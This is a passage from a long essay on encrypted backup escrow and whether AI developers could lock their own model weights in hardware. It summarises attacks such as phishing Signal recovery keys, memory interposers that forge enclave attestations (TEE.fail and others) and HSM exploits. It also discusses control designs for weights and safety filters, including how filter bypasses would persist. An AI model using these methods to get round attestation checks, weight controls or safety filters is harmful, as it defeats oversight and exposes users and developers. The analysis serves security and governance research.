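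The attackers had previously asked for verification codes and PINs, and now they wanted recovery keys as well. In one sample message, headed "Signal is here", they blame recent attacks on hackers from Iran and post-Soviet countries, tell the reader to set up a backup to avoid losing messages, and give instructions that include copying the recovery key to the clipboard. In another, they report a syncing fault and ask the reader to paste the key into the chat. Victims don't need to have a backup already, because the attackers talk them into making one.

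With the key, the attackers can read the victim's past private and group messages and take over the account. The takeover is probably possible because, besides using the key to open backups, Signal's published code derives a key for Secure Value Recovery from the same 64 characters.

Opening a new account with the same phone number doesn't help, because the stolen key remains valid and could let the attackers take over that account too. The FBI and CISA tell victims to generate a new recovery key in the app's settings, which stops the old one from working for future downloads. A new key doesn't protect a backup that the attackers have already downloaded.

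A guess limit doesn't help here, since the attackers enter the right key the first time. Forward secrecy tokens don't help much either. They protect messages the user has deleted, but the latest backup contains everything the user has kept, and someone with the recovery key can restore it just as the owner would. The most useful defence may be Signal's rule, quoted in Freedom of the Press Foundation's *PSA Signal backup hijacking attack*, that anyone who contacts a user inside the app and claims to be Signal support is a scammer.

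In *STEBR*, Singh (2026) cites the warning to argue that backups shouldn't depend on a single unchanging key. Singh proposes changing the key automatically so that a stolen one opens only recent history. Signal's tokens already protect old backups in a similar way. Singh would also split the current key among several devices or trusted people, and require a separate confirmation before anyone could restore a backup. Attackers who can persuade a victim to share a verification code might get the confirmation too. Splitting the key looks more promising, because an attacker could no longer get all of it in a single conversation. But the user would have to find several people or devices to hold the pieces, and be able to reach them after losing a phone.

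## Attacks on the hardware and designs that survive a broken device

Phones running Signal trust an enclave because an Intel processor signs a statement of which code the enclave is running. In October 2025, researchers published three cheap attacks on server enclaves, and two of them yielded the keys used to sign these statements. Researchers have also broken dedicated HSMs, in one case without physical access to the device.

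### A small board under the memory

An enclave's data doesn't fit inside the processor, so the processor encrypts it and keeps it in ordinary memory modules. In all three attacks, the attacker opens the server and inserts an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its slot.

Server processors encrypt this memory deterministically. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data at the same address produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. Someone watching the ciphertext can tell when a value repeats, and can sometimes work out a secret from the pattern. Intel's older enclaves for PCs resisted this by varying the encryption with every write. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) calls the server version a step back, made to raise protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Signal's second version relies on that extra memory.

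Battering RAM is the cheapest of the three attacks. KU Leuven, the researchers' university in Belgium, puts the cost of the interposer at less than 50 euros. The attack affects Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory, an older generation still widely used. According to The Hacker News, the interposer behaves normally at first, then redirects protected addresses so that the attacker can corrupt encrypted memory or replay its old contents. The software fixes that Intel and AMD released for an attack by the same team in 2024 don't stop this one.

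WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, uses an interposer that reads data without altering it. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the attack costs less than $1,000 in second-hand parts and reveals an SGX attestation key. The researchers told The Hacker News that an attacker with that key can "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running the code where anyone can inspect it.

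TEE.fail, from the same group, extended the method to DDR5, the memory in the newest servers. An earlier team had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with tweezers, soldering irons and outdated test instruments. They obtained something different from each chip maker's products:

- **Intel.** They extracted an attestation key from a machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. With it they could sign false attestations for SGX and for TDX, a newer system that protects whole virtual machines.
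- **AMD.** They extracted a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine on a Zen 5 processor, despite a feature that AMD had added to hide ciphertext from attackers.
- **Nvidia.** They presented an attestation from another computer's Nvidia chip as their own, and ran AI software without any protection while passing Nvidia's checks. They did this by forging the Intel attestation, without breaking the Nvidia chip itself.

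According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack takes about three minutes and requires physical access to the server as well as control of its operating system. An intruder would find it difficult to get both, but whoever runs the server already has them.

### A stolen key works anywhere

The researchers demonstrated TEE.fail on blockchain and AI services, not on Signal. But the attack makes the fake enclave that Matthew Green warned about in 2020 much cheaper to build. An attacker can buy a server with the right processor and extract its attestation key at home, without access to any of Signal's machines.

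An attacker still needs control over Signal's servers to use the fake, and Signal's own staff have that control. Unless the enclaves and phones also check which processor they are communicating with, an insider may need only about $1,000 of equipment to carry out the attack.

All the validators on a blockchain called Secret, the computers that process its transactions, kept the same master key inside their enclaves. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from one validator's enclave and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's confidential data. Machines in an escrow cluster share their secrets in much the same way.

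Intel replied to *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this type are outside what its products are designed to resist. Its notice lists third-generation Xeon processors as affected by the DDR4 attacks, and the fourth and fifth generations and Xeon 6 as affected by TEE.fail. AMD also considers such attacks out of scope. Excluding them is reasonable when the customer is, for example, a bank that rents a cloud server and trusts the provider to guard the building. It is a problem for an escrow service that promises to protect backups from its own operator, who may be the one opening the case.

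Intel told the researchers that it can't change the memory encryption on existing processors with an update. In September 2026, *TEE Anchor* still described new hardware as the only real fix. It proposes that organisations vouch for the machines they keep in guarded sites. Chuang and colleagues report that some blockchain services have begun checking a server's location or accepting only listed processors. These measures could help considerably for a company like Signal, which rented its SVR3 servers from cloud providers. Signal's staff could no longer use a server at home, because the cloud provider would have to vouch for it.

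Guarding a building doesn't stop software attacks. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used only software to extract the root seed for the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. A service that accepted attestations only from listed processors would still accept a false one if the seed had been stolen from a listed processor.

### Dedicated modules have failed too

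Jean-Baptiste Bédrune and Gabriel Campana, from the security team at Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency, carried out the best-known HSM compromise. Ledger's *BlackHat2019 presentation* (2019) reports that they found 14 vulnerabilities in one model. Together, these let a remote attacker run any code on the HSM and steal every secret key.

Ledger didn't name the manufacturer. CERT-EU's *A Hardware Security Module is found not immune to hacking* (2019), a memo from the EU institutions' computer security team, reports that Gemalto confirmed that the affected model was its SafeNet ProtectServer and that it had patched the device. The module held a Level 3 validation under FIPS 140-2, the US government's standard for such modules, and CERT-EU concluded that certification is not enough to guarantee security. An attacker could also leave a backdoor that survived updates, so the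 patch did not clean an already compromised device.

"Remote" here means from the computer the HSM is connected to. An ordinary customer can restrict access to that computer, but an escrow company runs it and so has access already. A flaw like this would therefore have let the company open its users' records without physically tampering with the HSM, even if it had destroyed its administrator cards.

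Later HSM flaws took more effort to exploit. Google's security researchers reported one in Entrust's nShield appliances, and NIST's *CVE-2025-59703* (2025) lists it as an access control failure. Entrust's *Understanding the nShield Connect Appliance Security Advisory, published August 28, 2025* (2025) says that an attacker needs physical access and time, and that no customer had reported an attack. Entrust released a software update and ships new units with it installed. It says customers are supposed to keep the appliances in physically secure rooms, but in an escrow service, the company that promised it had destroyed its administrator access also controls entry to the room.

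In 2024, a flaw in a cryptographic library from the chip maker Infineon affected the YubiHSM 2, a small and relatively cheap HSM. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03 Infineon ECDSA Private Key Recovery* (2024) rates the flaw as moderate because an attacker needs to have the device and specialised equipment. Firmware version 2.4.0 and later is not affected.

These cases don't show that HSMs are as weak as enclaves, because an HSM runs much less code and is designed to resist someone who has physical possession of it. The damage from a break also spreads less easily. An attacker who breaks a second-hand HSM learns a method, but still has to apply it to a device in Apple's or WhatsApp's cluster to get users' keys, whereas an attestation key from any suitable Intel server can help someone impersonate an enclave elsewhere. But HSMs are harder for researchers to examine, because the devices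 are expensive and their software is usually secret. A short list of published flaws is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a common processor.

### The owner who can't install the patch

Gemalto's and Entrust's ordinary customers could install an update and keep using their devices, but a company that has destroyed its administrator cards may be unable to. It would then have to build a new fleet of HSMs and wait for users' phones to switch to it.

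Yubico made a similar choice for its YubiKeys, small devices that people use to log in to websites. heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* reports that nobody can change their firmware after production, so owners affected by the Infineon flaw couldn't patch them. An owner worried about the flaw has to buy a new key and register it with each website. Replacing the modules in an escrow fleet is harder because it depends on millions of phones, some of which have been lost or destroyed.

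During the move, the company must either shut the old fleet early and strand people who have lost their phones, or keep it running and leave the old records exposed. Google faces the same dilemma with a leaking cluster. Publishing the details early would help users decide what to do, but would also help attackers who can reach the old devices.

A new record does not protect a user whose old one has already leaked. An insider who copied the encrypted records before the migration, and later extracts the private key from a flawed HSM that should have been destroyed, can guess PINs against the old copies. If the phone sealed the same backup key to the new fleet, a correct guess also opens current backups. A full repair therefore requires a new backup key and a backup encrypted with it.

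A flaw that lets somebody run their own code on the HSM also undoes the company's attempt to lock itself out. The company gave up its official way to change the HSM's program, but it can exploit the flaw as well as any other attacker can, and it has easier access to the machines. The risk grows the longer an HSM is in service, because its hardware and code stay the same for years while researchers keep finding new attacks.

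Signal and Google can install corrected code on their existing hardware, but that doesn't repair the underlying chip. A company worried about TEE.fail can't solve the problem by buying new hardware until a manufacturer sells a server processor with better memory encryption.

### Forty modules out of 3,100

*SafetyPin* (Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and Mazières, 2020) presents the design and prototype of a backup system built on the assumption that some of its hardware will fail. In Apple's and Google's systems, a thief who breaks into one HSM gets the private key to every record in its cluster. SafetyPin gives every HSM its own key and hides which HSMs can open a particular user's backup.

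To make a backup:

1. The phone hashes the PIN together with the username and a random public value. The result selects 40 HSMs from a fleet of 3,100.
2. The phone encrypts the backup with a random key and splits that key into 40 shares, any 20 of which can rebuild it.
3. It encrypts one share to each selected HSM and uploads the results. Nobody can tell from an encrypted share which HSM can open it.

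A new phone repeats the first step with the PIN the user types and contacts the same 40 HSMs. If the PIN is wrong, the phone contacts a different set, which can't decrypt the shares. The HSMs never receive the PIN or a hash of it, because contacting the right set already shows that the user knows the PIN.

The design tolerates the seizure of one-sixteenth of the fleet, or about 194 HSMs. If these are a random selection, an attacker who tries one particular PIN will on average hold two or three of the 40 HSMs it selects. The probability of holding at least 20 is roughly

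∑ₖ₌₂₀⁴⁰ C(40, k) (1/16)ᵏ (15/16)⁴⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁴

where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k HSMs out of 40. That is about 3 in 100 trillion.

A clever attacker could use one victim's username to work out which HSMs the most popular PINs select, then steal those instead of choosing at random. With 194 HSMs, they could collect 20 for each of nine PINs, and cover a few more PINs where the sets overlap. Dauterman and colleagues proved that, with 40 HSMs per user, the chance of success is at most about 112 times that of a single PIN guess, however the attacker chooses which HSMs to steal. For a random six-digit PIN, that is about 1 in 9,000.

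### A public log and a key that forgets

An attacker with no stolen HSMs could still try PINs one by one, so the HSMs need a guess limit. Separate counts on each HSM can't enforce this limit because each guess goes to a different set of HSMs, so no HSM responds until the company has recorded the recovery attempt in a shared log. The basic design allows one attempt per user, and a small change allows five.

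The company stores the log, and the HSMs check that it never removes or alters an entry. Each HSM checks randomly chosen parts of every update and signs the update only if those parts are correct. With thousands of HSMs, an honest one will almost certainly examine any part that the company has falsified. The company may occasionally empty the log to save space, which resets the guess counts, but the HSMs allow only a fixed number of resets.

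If the company publishes the log, a user could find out that somebody had tried to recover their backup, even if the attacker had guessed the PIN correctly. The phone could also require an outside organisation to sign the latest version of the log before any HSM releases a share.

After a recovery, each HSM destroys its ability to decrypt that record. Its private key consists of many small pieces, and the HSM deletes the ones needed for the record. The full key is more than 64 megabytes, far too large for a small HSM, so the company stores it encrypted. The HSM keeps one short key that unlocks the rest, and it replaces that short key after each deletion. Even someone who had saved every old file and later seized the entire fleet could not open the recovered backup.

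### What the prototype cost

The team tested SafetyPin on a Pixel 4 phone and 100 SoloKeys, which are $20 USB security keys. Preparing a backup took 0.37 seconds and recovering its key took 1.01 seconds, not counting the time to encrypt or decrypt the backup itself. The company would update the log about every ten minutes, so a user would also wait a few minutes before recovery could start.

From these measurements, Dauterman and colleagues estimated the hardware cost of a service with a billion users who each recover once a year:

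| HSM | Price of one | Number needed | Seized HSMs tolerated | Total hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoloKey | $20 | 3,037 | 189 | $60,700 |
| YubiHSM 2 | $650 | 1,732 | 108 | $1.1 million |
| SafeNet A700 | $18,468 | 40 | 2 | $738,700 |
| SafeNet A700, larger fleet | $18,468 | 800 | 50 | $14.8 million |

Storing four gigabytes for each user would cost about $600 million a year, so even the most expensive fleet in the table would add only about 2.5%. The figures don't include the staff, buildings and key ceremonies needed for a fleet 50 to 100 times larger than usual. Each phone would also have to download about two megabytes of new public keys a day.

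SafetyPin is vulnerable during recovery, when an insider who sees which 40 HSMs a phone contacts can test PINs offline. If they can break into those HSMs before the deletion finishes, they can also take the backup. Otherwise they get only the PIN, but many people reuse it on their next phone. The team suggested hiding the random value from the first step in a second set of HSMs, but had not analysed how well this would protect a large number of users.

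The limit of one-sixteenth also assumes that breaking 194 HSMs is much harder than breaking one. This is true of theft, especially if the company spreads the fleet over 16 or more sites, but not of a flaw like the one Ledger found, which an insider could exploit from the connected computers. If all 3,100 HSMs came from one manufacturer and ran the same code, the attacker could repeat the attack on every one.

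### Juicebox after its developers left

Juicebox, the software behind XChat's key storage, lets a company spread a secret across servers called realms. Trapp and Ongaro (2025) published the design in *Juicebox Protocol*. According to Cryptography Engineering, by June 2025 the project had been closed for more than a year and nobody was actively maintaining the code. The code remains open source and includes a version for nShield HSMs with a written ceremony for destroying the administrator cards.

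X still uses it and has answered some of the criticism from that summer. X's *Cryptography primer* says that X runs three realms, two of them in HSMs, and that recovery requires shares from any two, so at least one HSM must take part. Each realm deletes its share after 20 wrong passcodes. X controls the third realm's software and could make it answer without limit. A dishonest operator would then need only one HSM's answer per guess and would get up to 40 guesses, unless the two HSM realms share a count.

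X has also published a record of its key ceremony, including nearly seven hours of video. Garrett had not watched all of it when writing the post *Where are we on XChat security?* in October 2025, and could not confirm that the published keys came from the ceremony. Garrett's main objection is that the app requests the realms' public keys from X's server each time it starts, without requesting an attestation from the HSMs. Even if the published keys did come from the ceremony, X could send one user different keys, place its own machine between that user and the HSMs, and collect the shares. When Garrett checked, the server was sending the published keys, but nothing in the app would have prevented a substitution.

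### Devices, makers and organisations

Spreading a secret over many devices, as SafetyPin does, protects against theft and against an employee who can reach only one data centre. It costs little per user and can keep working when individual devices fail, but it does not protect against a flaw that all the devices share.

Using hardware from several makers helps protect against shared flaws, but less than one might expect from the number of brands. Signal's SVR3 split secrets among Intel, AMD and Amazon hardware and needed all three shares to recover them. Battering RAM and TEE.fail each affected both Intel and AMD, because both had made the same compromise in their memory encryption. Signal had withdrawn SVR3 about six months before these attacks, but it would probably have withstood both, since neither targeted Amazon's Nitro.

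Neither approach protects much against a company that controls every server and decides which public keys its app accepts. That protection requires separate organisations to run the servers, ideally in different countries, so that no single management or court can command them all. Nora Trapp has warned companies against running all the servers themselves. But suitable partners are scarce, as Signal found, and each one might close or go offline. Dauterman and colleagues suggested that smaller companies could share a SafetyPin fleet, with each guarding part of it.

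In *Chorus*, Rathee, Dauterman and colleagues (2026) propose having committees of about 1,000 users' devices guard secrets. The system replaces each committee every few minutes, before an attacker can break into enough of its members. With 100 million users, it can tolerate 50 million devices being offline and 10 million being under an attacker's control. Once every four months, each phone would do less than 30 seconds of work and transfer 13.2 megabytes.

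Chorus needs no HSMs or enclaves, and the company's server only coordinates the phones. But the company would normally also write the phones' app, and a dishonest update could give the company control of far more than 10 million devices. Users would still need a way to check the software they install.

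## Whether finished model weights could be bound in the same way

AI developers might also want to put their models' weights beyond their own reach. A language model consists mainly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy can run the model or retrain it to remove its safeguards. A developer that locked up its weights as Apple locked up its users' backup keys could promise that the weights would never leave its servers, or never run without a safety filter, and a thief or new management would find that promise hard to break.

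### Five conditions that the backup systems meet

Self-binding works for backup keys because the backup systems largely meet five conditions:

1. No copy of the secret exists outside the hardware and the user's device.
2. The rule is as simple as a counter.
3. The code rarely changes.
4. The user's device can refuse a false fleet.
5. The people concerned can survive losing what the hardware holds.

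Signal stretches the condition about code, because it replaces its enclaves so often. Model weights have trouble with all five.

A phone creates a backup key, keeps it, and seals a spare copy to the HSMs. Model weights form in the memory of a whole training cluster, and the developer regularly saves complete copies, called checkpoints, so that training can resume after a crash. Staff later copy the finished weights to test them, to make smaller and cheaper versions, and to install them in data centres. Apple could check the serial numbers on its administrator cards and destroy the cards in a blender, but a developer that deletes its files can't prove that nobody kept a copy. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warns that insecure backups may defeat the confidentiality of the weights.

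A developer that deletes every copy of a model's weights can train a very similar model again if it still has the data and code, whereas nobody can recreate a random key once every copy is gone.

To enforce a limit of ten guesses, a hardware security module only has to count the guesses and compare the count with ten. Some rules for weights are nearly as simple, such as releasing a key only to a server that runs a particular program. But many of the rules that people want from AI developers depend on what a request means. A rule against helping anyone build a biological weapon, for example, requires distinguishing a virologist's question from a terrorist's, which can't be done by counting. It would take a filter, and hardware can ensure that the filter runs but not that it classifies questions correctly.

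HSM code can stay the same for years because the task of counting guesses doesn't change. Pattern Labs and Anthropic think the program that loads and runs a model might not need frequent changes either, since one well-designed loader can run many models. However, the loader depends on drivers, chip firmware and math libraries, which their makers update to fix security flaws and to get more computation out of expensive chips.

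The phone's ability to reject a false fleet is harder to reproduce for model weights. A phone holds the secret while it checks the hardware, and its owner wants the guess limit. With weights, the developer holds the secret and is also the party the rule should restrain. A customer's app can check a server's attestation before sending a question, but if the check fails, the app can withhold only the question. The developer may be running another copy for someone else on servers the app never contacts. A customer who wants help with a cyberattack also has no reason to reject a server without a filter.

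For model weights, the condition about copies conflicts with the condition about loss. A company whose HSMs fail can ask users to enrol again, because their phones still have the keys. A developer that had destroyed every other copy of its weights would have no such backup and would lose the model along with the HSMs. Keeping a spare copy would prevent that loss, but then the developer would not have bound itself.

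### Thirty-two bytes and a terabyte

WhatsApp's backup key is 32 bytes long. A model with a trillion parameters (individual weights) takes up about a terabyte at one byte each, which is 31 billion times as much. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models of 2025 at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters.

The developer can encrypt the weights and give the HSM only the key, so the HSM doesn't need room for a terabyte of data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that this much data can exceed what a cipher can safely encrypt under one key, but the developer could use several keys and seal them all to the HSMs.

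The model's size matters more when it runs. An HSM's job is done once it returns a backup key to the user entitled to it. A model can't answer questions while its weights are encrypted. Homomorphic encryption would get around this by letting a computer calculate on encrypted data, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider it too immature for models of this size. Every server that runs the model must therefore keep the weights readable while it is in service, so the developer has to protect all those servers, not just a few HSMs.

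A large model also usually needs several accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the calculation, joined by fast connections. Some accelerators, including Nvidia's H100, can act as enclaves themselves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left the security of the connections between accelerators out of their design.

### A design with the cards destroyed

Suppose a developer accepts these difficulties and tries to copy Apple as closely as it can. The design might work like this:

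1. The developer publishes the source code of its inference program, the software that loads the weights and answers requests. Outsiders compile the code and confirm its measurement, the hash that identifies it in an attestation.
2. In a witnessed key ceremony, the developer sets up an HSM fleet that will release a key only to a server whose attestation shows that measurement. It then destroys the administrator cards.
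3. An enclave encrypts the finished weights with a new random key and seals that key to the fleet. The developer puts the encrypted file in ordinary storage and deletes every readable copy.
4. When a server starts, its enclave creates a temporary key pair and sends the HSMs an attestation that includes the public half. The HSMs check the signature and the measurement, then return the weights key in a form that only this enclave can decrypt.
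5. The enclave decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerators over an encrypted connection.

The exchange in step 4 follows the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. In their most convenient version, a cloud company's key management service holds the key, and the developer's account sets the rules for releasing it. They warn that anyone who can change those rules can in effect decrypt the model. A thief who took over the account would need only a "simple policy edit". Destroying the administrator cards removes that option for both the thief and the developer.

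### What the design could enforce

The clearest rule is that the weights never leave the server. The published program has no command to export them, and nobody can add one. A bug might still let them out, so the program could also limit how much data each server sends, for example to 20 kilobytes a second, which is enough to send text to about 100 users at once. At that rate, one server would need about 19 months to send a terabyte, but a thousand compromised servers could each send a different part and finish in 14 hours. The limit doesn't help if the bug exposes the key that encrypts the stored weights, because the key is only 32 bytes and fits in one short reply. Anyone with the key could then decrypt a stolen copy of the file elsewhere.

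A developer could also commit itself to a safety filter. The inference program would check that it had loaded the right filter before answering, so the developer couldn't switch the filter off for an important customer. The developer might still want to add filters as it learned about new dangers. The program could let the operator add filters but never remove the original, and send an answer only if every filter passes it. A badly chosen addition would then block too much, but it couldn't let through anything the original filter blocks.

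Finally, the HSMs could require several parties to approve each use. They might release the key only after three of five named organisations had signed a request. Each approval should expire, since a server that already has the key could otherwise keep answering indefinitely. The operator may control the servers' clocks, so a limit on the number of answers is safer than an expiry date. If one approval covers 200 releases of the key, and the program shuts down after a million answers, the organisations have approved at most 200 × 1,000,000 = 200 million answers. Like any counter, this limit is vulnerable to an attacker who can roll back a server's memory to get more answers.

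### Where the design fails

A single readable copy of the weights left over from training defeats all of these rules, because it will run on ordinary servers with no filter and no approvals. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to prevent this. A developer can harden its training servers and destroy the readable weights as soon as it has encrypted them, though outsiders have to trust that it destroyed them. Alternatively, it can train inside an enclave so that readable copies never exist outside, but this requires attested training, which is a harder problem than running a finished model.

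The filter also cannot be improved after the ceremony. If somebody later finds a phrasing that gets past it, that phrasing will keep working on the original filter, and the developer can only add another filter that might catch it.

Hardware flaws are more serious for model weights than for backup escrow. The HSMs release the weights key based on attestations, which attacks like TEE.fail make cheap to forge, so a single false attestation could be enough to get the key. If a backup cluster's private key leaks, the attacker still has to guess each user's password, and a strong password may resist guessing. The weights have no second layer of protection, so an attacker with the key gets the whole model at once.

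The developer couldn't repair the published program either. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn about "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attacks, in which a thief starts an old, flawed version of a program that still has permission to decrypt the weights. They advise developers to withdraw that permission when they retire a version, but nobody could withdraw it once the cards were destroyed.

A better design might list several programs at the ceremony and let a group of outsiders later remove programs from the list but not add any. Each removal would make the weights safer but bring the developer closer to losing access to them, because removing the last program would lock the model permanently.

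Hardware also wears out. The HSMs verify that a server is genuine by checking its manufacturer's signing keys, and a later generation of processors might use keys that the HSMs weren't set up to accept. The developer could keep running the model on its stock of old machines, but it would eventually run out of them.

A developer that has bound one model can still release its successor without any restrictions. If Apple introduces a weaker fleet, the old one keeps protecting the records sealed to it, and those records remain worth protecting. Customers of an AI developer, however, tend to move to newer models. In September 2026, a US appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its systems, partly because the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate the model's design, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply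 chain risk*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", but the court answered that the company shapes each new version through training and that the military can't use systems "trapped in amber".

### Private AI clouds and whom they bind

Several companies already run AI services designed to keep their own staff from reading users' requests. *OpenPcc* (2026) explains that in an ordinary private cloud, the company controls both the hardware and software and can read essentially everything. A private AI cloud prevents this with enclaves or similar protected hardware, and with attestations that the user's device checks.

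*Private Cloud Compute*, which describes a system Apple introduced in 2024, requires that the system have no privileged interface that would let the engineers who run it bypass its privacy protections. It also requires Apple to enforce its guarantees by technical means, without relying on outside components that are hard to analyse. This is close to the reasoning for destroying administrator access to the hardware security modules.

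In 2026, Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, where it runs on Nvidia accelerators and Intel processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a ledger of all the Google hardware in the fleet, which lets Apple add entries but not remove them. For parts that could leak users' data if compromised, the attestation depends on at least two independent manufacturers. One forged signature, like those that the TEE.fail researchers produced, should therefore not be enough to pass attestation. Apple publishes the software for inspection and gives security researchers access to working servers, which it has never done for its escrow HSMs. But it "retains complete control over PCC software", and Apple devices trust whatever software Apple approves.

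Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a similar service that runs Gemini models. Administrators can't access users' data even in an emergency, when companies normally allow special access. Relays run by other companies hide users' network addresses, which makes it hard for an insider to single out one person's requests. Google publishes a hash of each application program before it handles any requests, and users' devices refuse servers that can't show they hold the right key.

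Google issues that key itself, after its own systems check the server. It said in November 2025 that it planned to let outside experts inspect this evidence. In the meantime, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) reviewed the system for NCC Group, the company that audited Google's backup vault. They spent 21 person-days on the architecture, then examined selected components in detail. Google also installs frequent updates to fix security flaws and improve performance. Unlike the backup vault, Private AI Compute discards a user's data at the end of each session, so Google can change the code without destroying anything a user needs.

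Meta built Private Processing for AI features in WhatsApp. According to sysdesign-wiki's summary of Meta's April 2025 description, it uses enclaves, attestation, a public log and servers that keep no data between requests. Smaller developers offer businesses similar protection. Cohere's *Security Model*, for example, describes a service designed to hide prompts and responses even from the infrastructure operator.

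All these services restrict what the operator can do with users' data. Apple or Google could still retrain a model, make its filters stricter or weaker, and serve the new version without breaking any privacy promise. The same systems could also protect model weights, and *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that this gives AI developers a second reason to build them. If the weights are readable only inside the protected servers, a thief has to break the same defences that guard users' requests.

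Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design that lets a developer run its model in another company's data centre without giving that company a copy. They add that the developer of a model with dangerous capabilities may want to keep the weights confidential "from their inception", so that even the developer has no direct access. They draw on a RAND report about securing weights against the world's most capable states. The report's top two security levels require audited and signed code, and an encryption key that protected hardware creates and never releases.

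That goes further than the private AI clouds, but the aim is still to prevent theft. If the developer's staff can't read the weights, an intruder who takes over their accounts can't either. The developer can still approve another program and run the weights in it. To bind itself, it would have to give up or share that power.

### Proposals that bind the developer

One proposal, FlexHEG, puts the restriction in the chips. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a study for ARIA, a British government research agency. As *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes it, a tamper-proof box encloses each powerful AI chip together with a small supervisor processor, which watches every instruction and data transfer. The supervisor can stop the chip from exceeding agreed limits and prove to outsiders what the chip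 has been doing without revealing the developer's secrets.

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider both building the supervisor into chips and adding equipment to existing ones. One option is an interlock, a gate between the chip and the network, which they would make by repurposing the chip's network connection. They also discuss encrypted clusters of sealed chips.

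Several of the proposed uses concern training, but this arrangement could also hold finished weights. The supervisor could block weights from leaving a chip unless it had encrypted them for another sealed chip in the same cluster. In the design with destroyed cards, the ban on exporting weights depends on the inference program having no serious bugs. Here the developer could change its inference software freely, because the supervisor would enforce the ban from outside that software. A small gate that checks where data is going is also easier to audit than a program that runs a whole model, though it would still have to let the model's answers out.

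Apple set up its system so that nobody can change the rules, whereas FlexHEG could let several parties agree on limits and adjust them later. Petrie and colleagues devote a separate part of their study to FlexHEG's uses in governance, including international treaties. Adjustable limits would let the parties correct mistakes, but a majority of them could also agree to weaken a limit.

FlexHEG was still a concept in 2025. The box would have to withstand attacks by an owner with plenty of money, unlimited time and physical possession of the chip, and the attacks on server enclaves suggest that this is hard. A developer could also buy ordinary chips for work it didn't want supervised, unless a law or treaty prevented it.

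Shared custody needs less new hardware. The developer could split the weights key into five shares, keep one, and give the others to, for example, a cloud company, a university, an insurer and a public safety institute. If any three shares can rebuild the key, the developer needs the consent of two outsiders, and the weights can still be decrypted after two shares are lost. If all five are required, every holder has a veto, but losing one share makes the encrypted weights unrecoverable. The holders would have to stay reliable for years, whereas WhatsApp needed its cards only until its key ceremony ended.

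The key holders should also never rebuild the key on a computer that the developer controls, because the developer could then keep a copy and ignore them. Each holder would check a server's attestation and encrypt its share so that only that server could read it. Shared custody therefore still depends on enclaves, although an attacker with a false attestation would have to fool three organisations. An organisation that used a different method of checking, or kept a list of approved machines, might detect the false attestation.

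Leftover copies are as much of a problem here as before, as is finding suitable partners, which Signal struggled to do for much less sensitive secrets. No leading developer appears to have given outsiders a technical veto over the use of its weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic come closest with "controlled availability", under which the key service for a particularly risky model stays offline except when a server needs it. The developer can keep control over when the service is online, so this guards against thieves and careless staff but doesn't bind the company.

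### Losing the power to correct a model

An AI developer that bound finished model weights in this way would give up the power to change a model that nobody fully understands, whereas Apple gave up only the power to change a program that counts wrong guesses.

One reason to bind the weights is that the power to change them can be misused. An executive or an intruder who can retrain a model could give it a hidden loyalty, and a government could demand a version without safeguards. A developer may also be tempted to gradually weaken a filter that costs it sales. Customers who have carefully tested a model may prefer that it stay unchanged. If the developer can't make changes, coercing or bribing its staff achieves much less. Krstić gave a similar reason for destroying Apple's administrator cards.

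Developers who publish their weights already give up much of the power to correct them, because they can't recall the copies. A bound model would be safer than a published one in at least one respect, because a developer who could no longer change the model could still stop it by turning off the servers.

An argument against binding model weights is that models need correction far more often than HSMs do. Developers train them on huge amounts of data and can't test every situation, so users will find harmful behaviour that the developer missed. The developer of an ordinary service can then retrain the model or rewrite its filter, but the developer of a bound one would have to either leave the fault in place or shut down a product that many customers depend on. It may well put off the shutdown, especially if the fault seems rare.

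Security has the same problem. Pattern Labs and Anthropic tell developers to install patches promptly, and they repeat RAND's advice that the owners of the most dangerous models should employ experts to look for unknown flaws. If the model were bound, those experts could do little about a flaw they found except recommend turning the model off.

Safety research could also suffer. Researchers learn about a model by examining its internal calculations and by retraining copies to see what changes, and they could do neither with a program that only answers questions. The developer could include research tools in the published program, but it would have to choose them before the ceremony, and each tool could be another way for the weights to leak.

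A permanent ban on exporting weights would limit the developer relatively little, since most corrections don't require a readable copy outside the protected servers. Permanently banning changes to the model's behaviour is much harder to justify while developers keep discovering faults after release, so sharing that power is probably better than destroying it. The HSMs could accept a new model or filter only after four of five organisations had signed it and a public notice period had passed, and let any one of the five stop the service at once.

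That arrangement would make it easy to stop a model and slow to loosen its rules, but would also delay urgent repairs. It would protect the model less well than destroying administrator access protects Apple's old backups, because any four signatories could approve a back door as well as a correction. A government with power over four of the signatories could order them to sign.

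## Whether training could be bound in the same way

Outsiders who approve a new model can judge it properly only if they know how the developer made it. They can't tell how it will behave by reading its trillion weights, and tests cover only the situations that someone thought of. A developer could therefore try to bind the process it uses to make and change its models, as well as the resulting weights.

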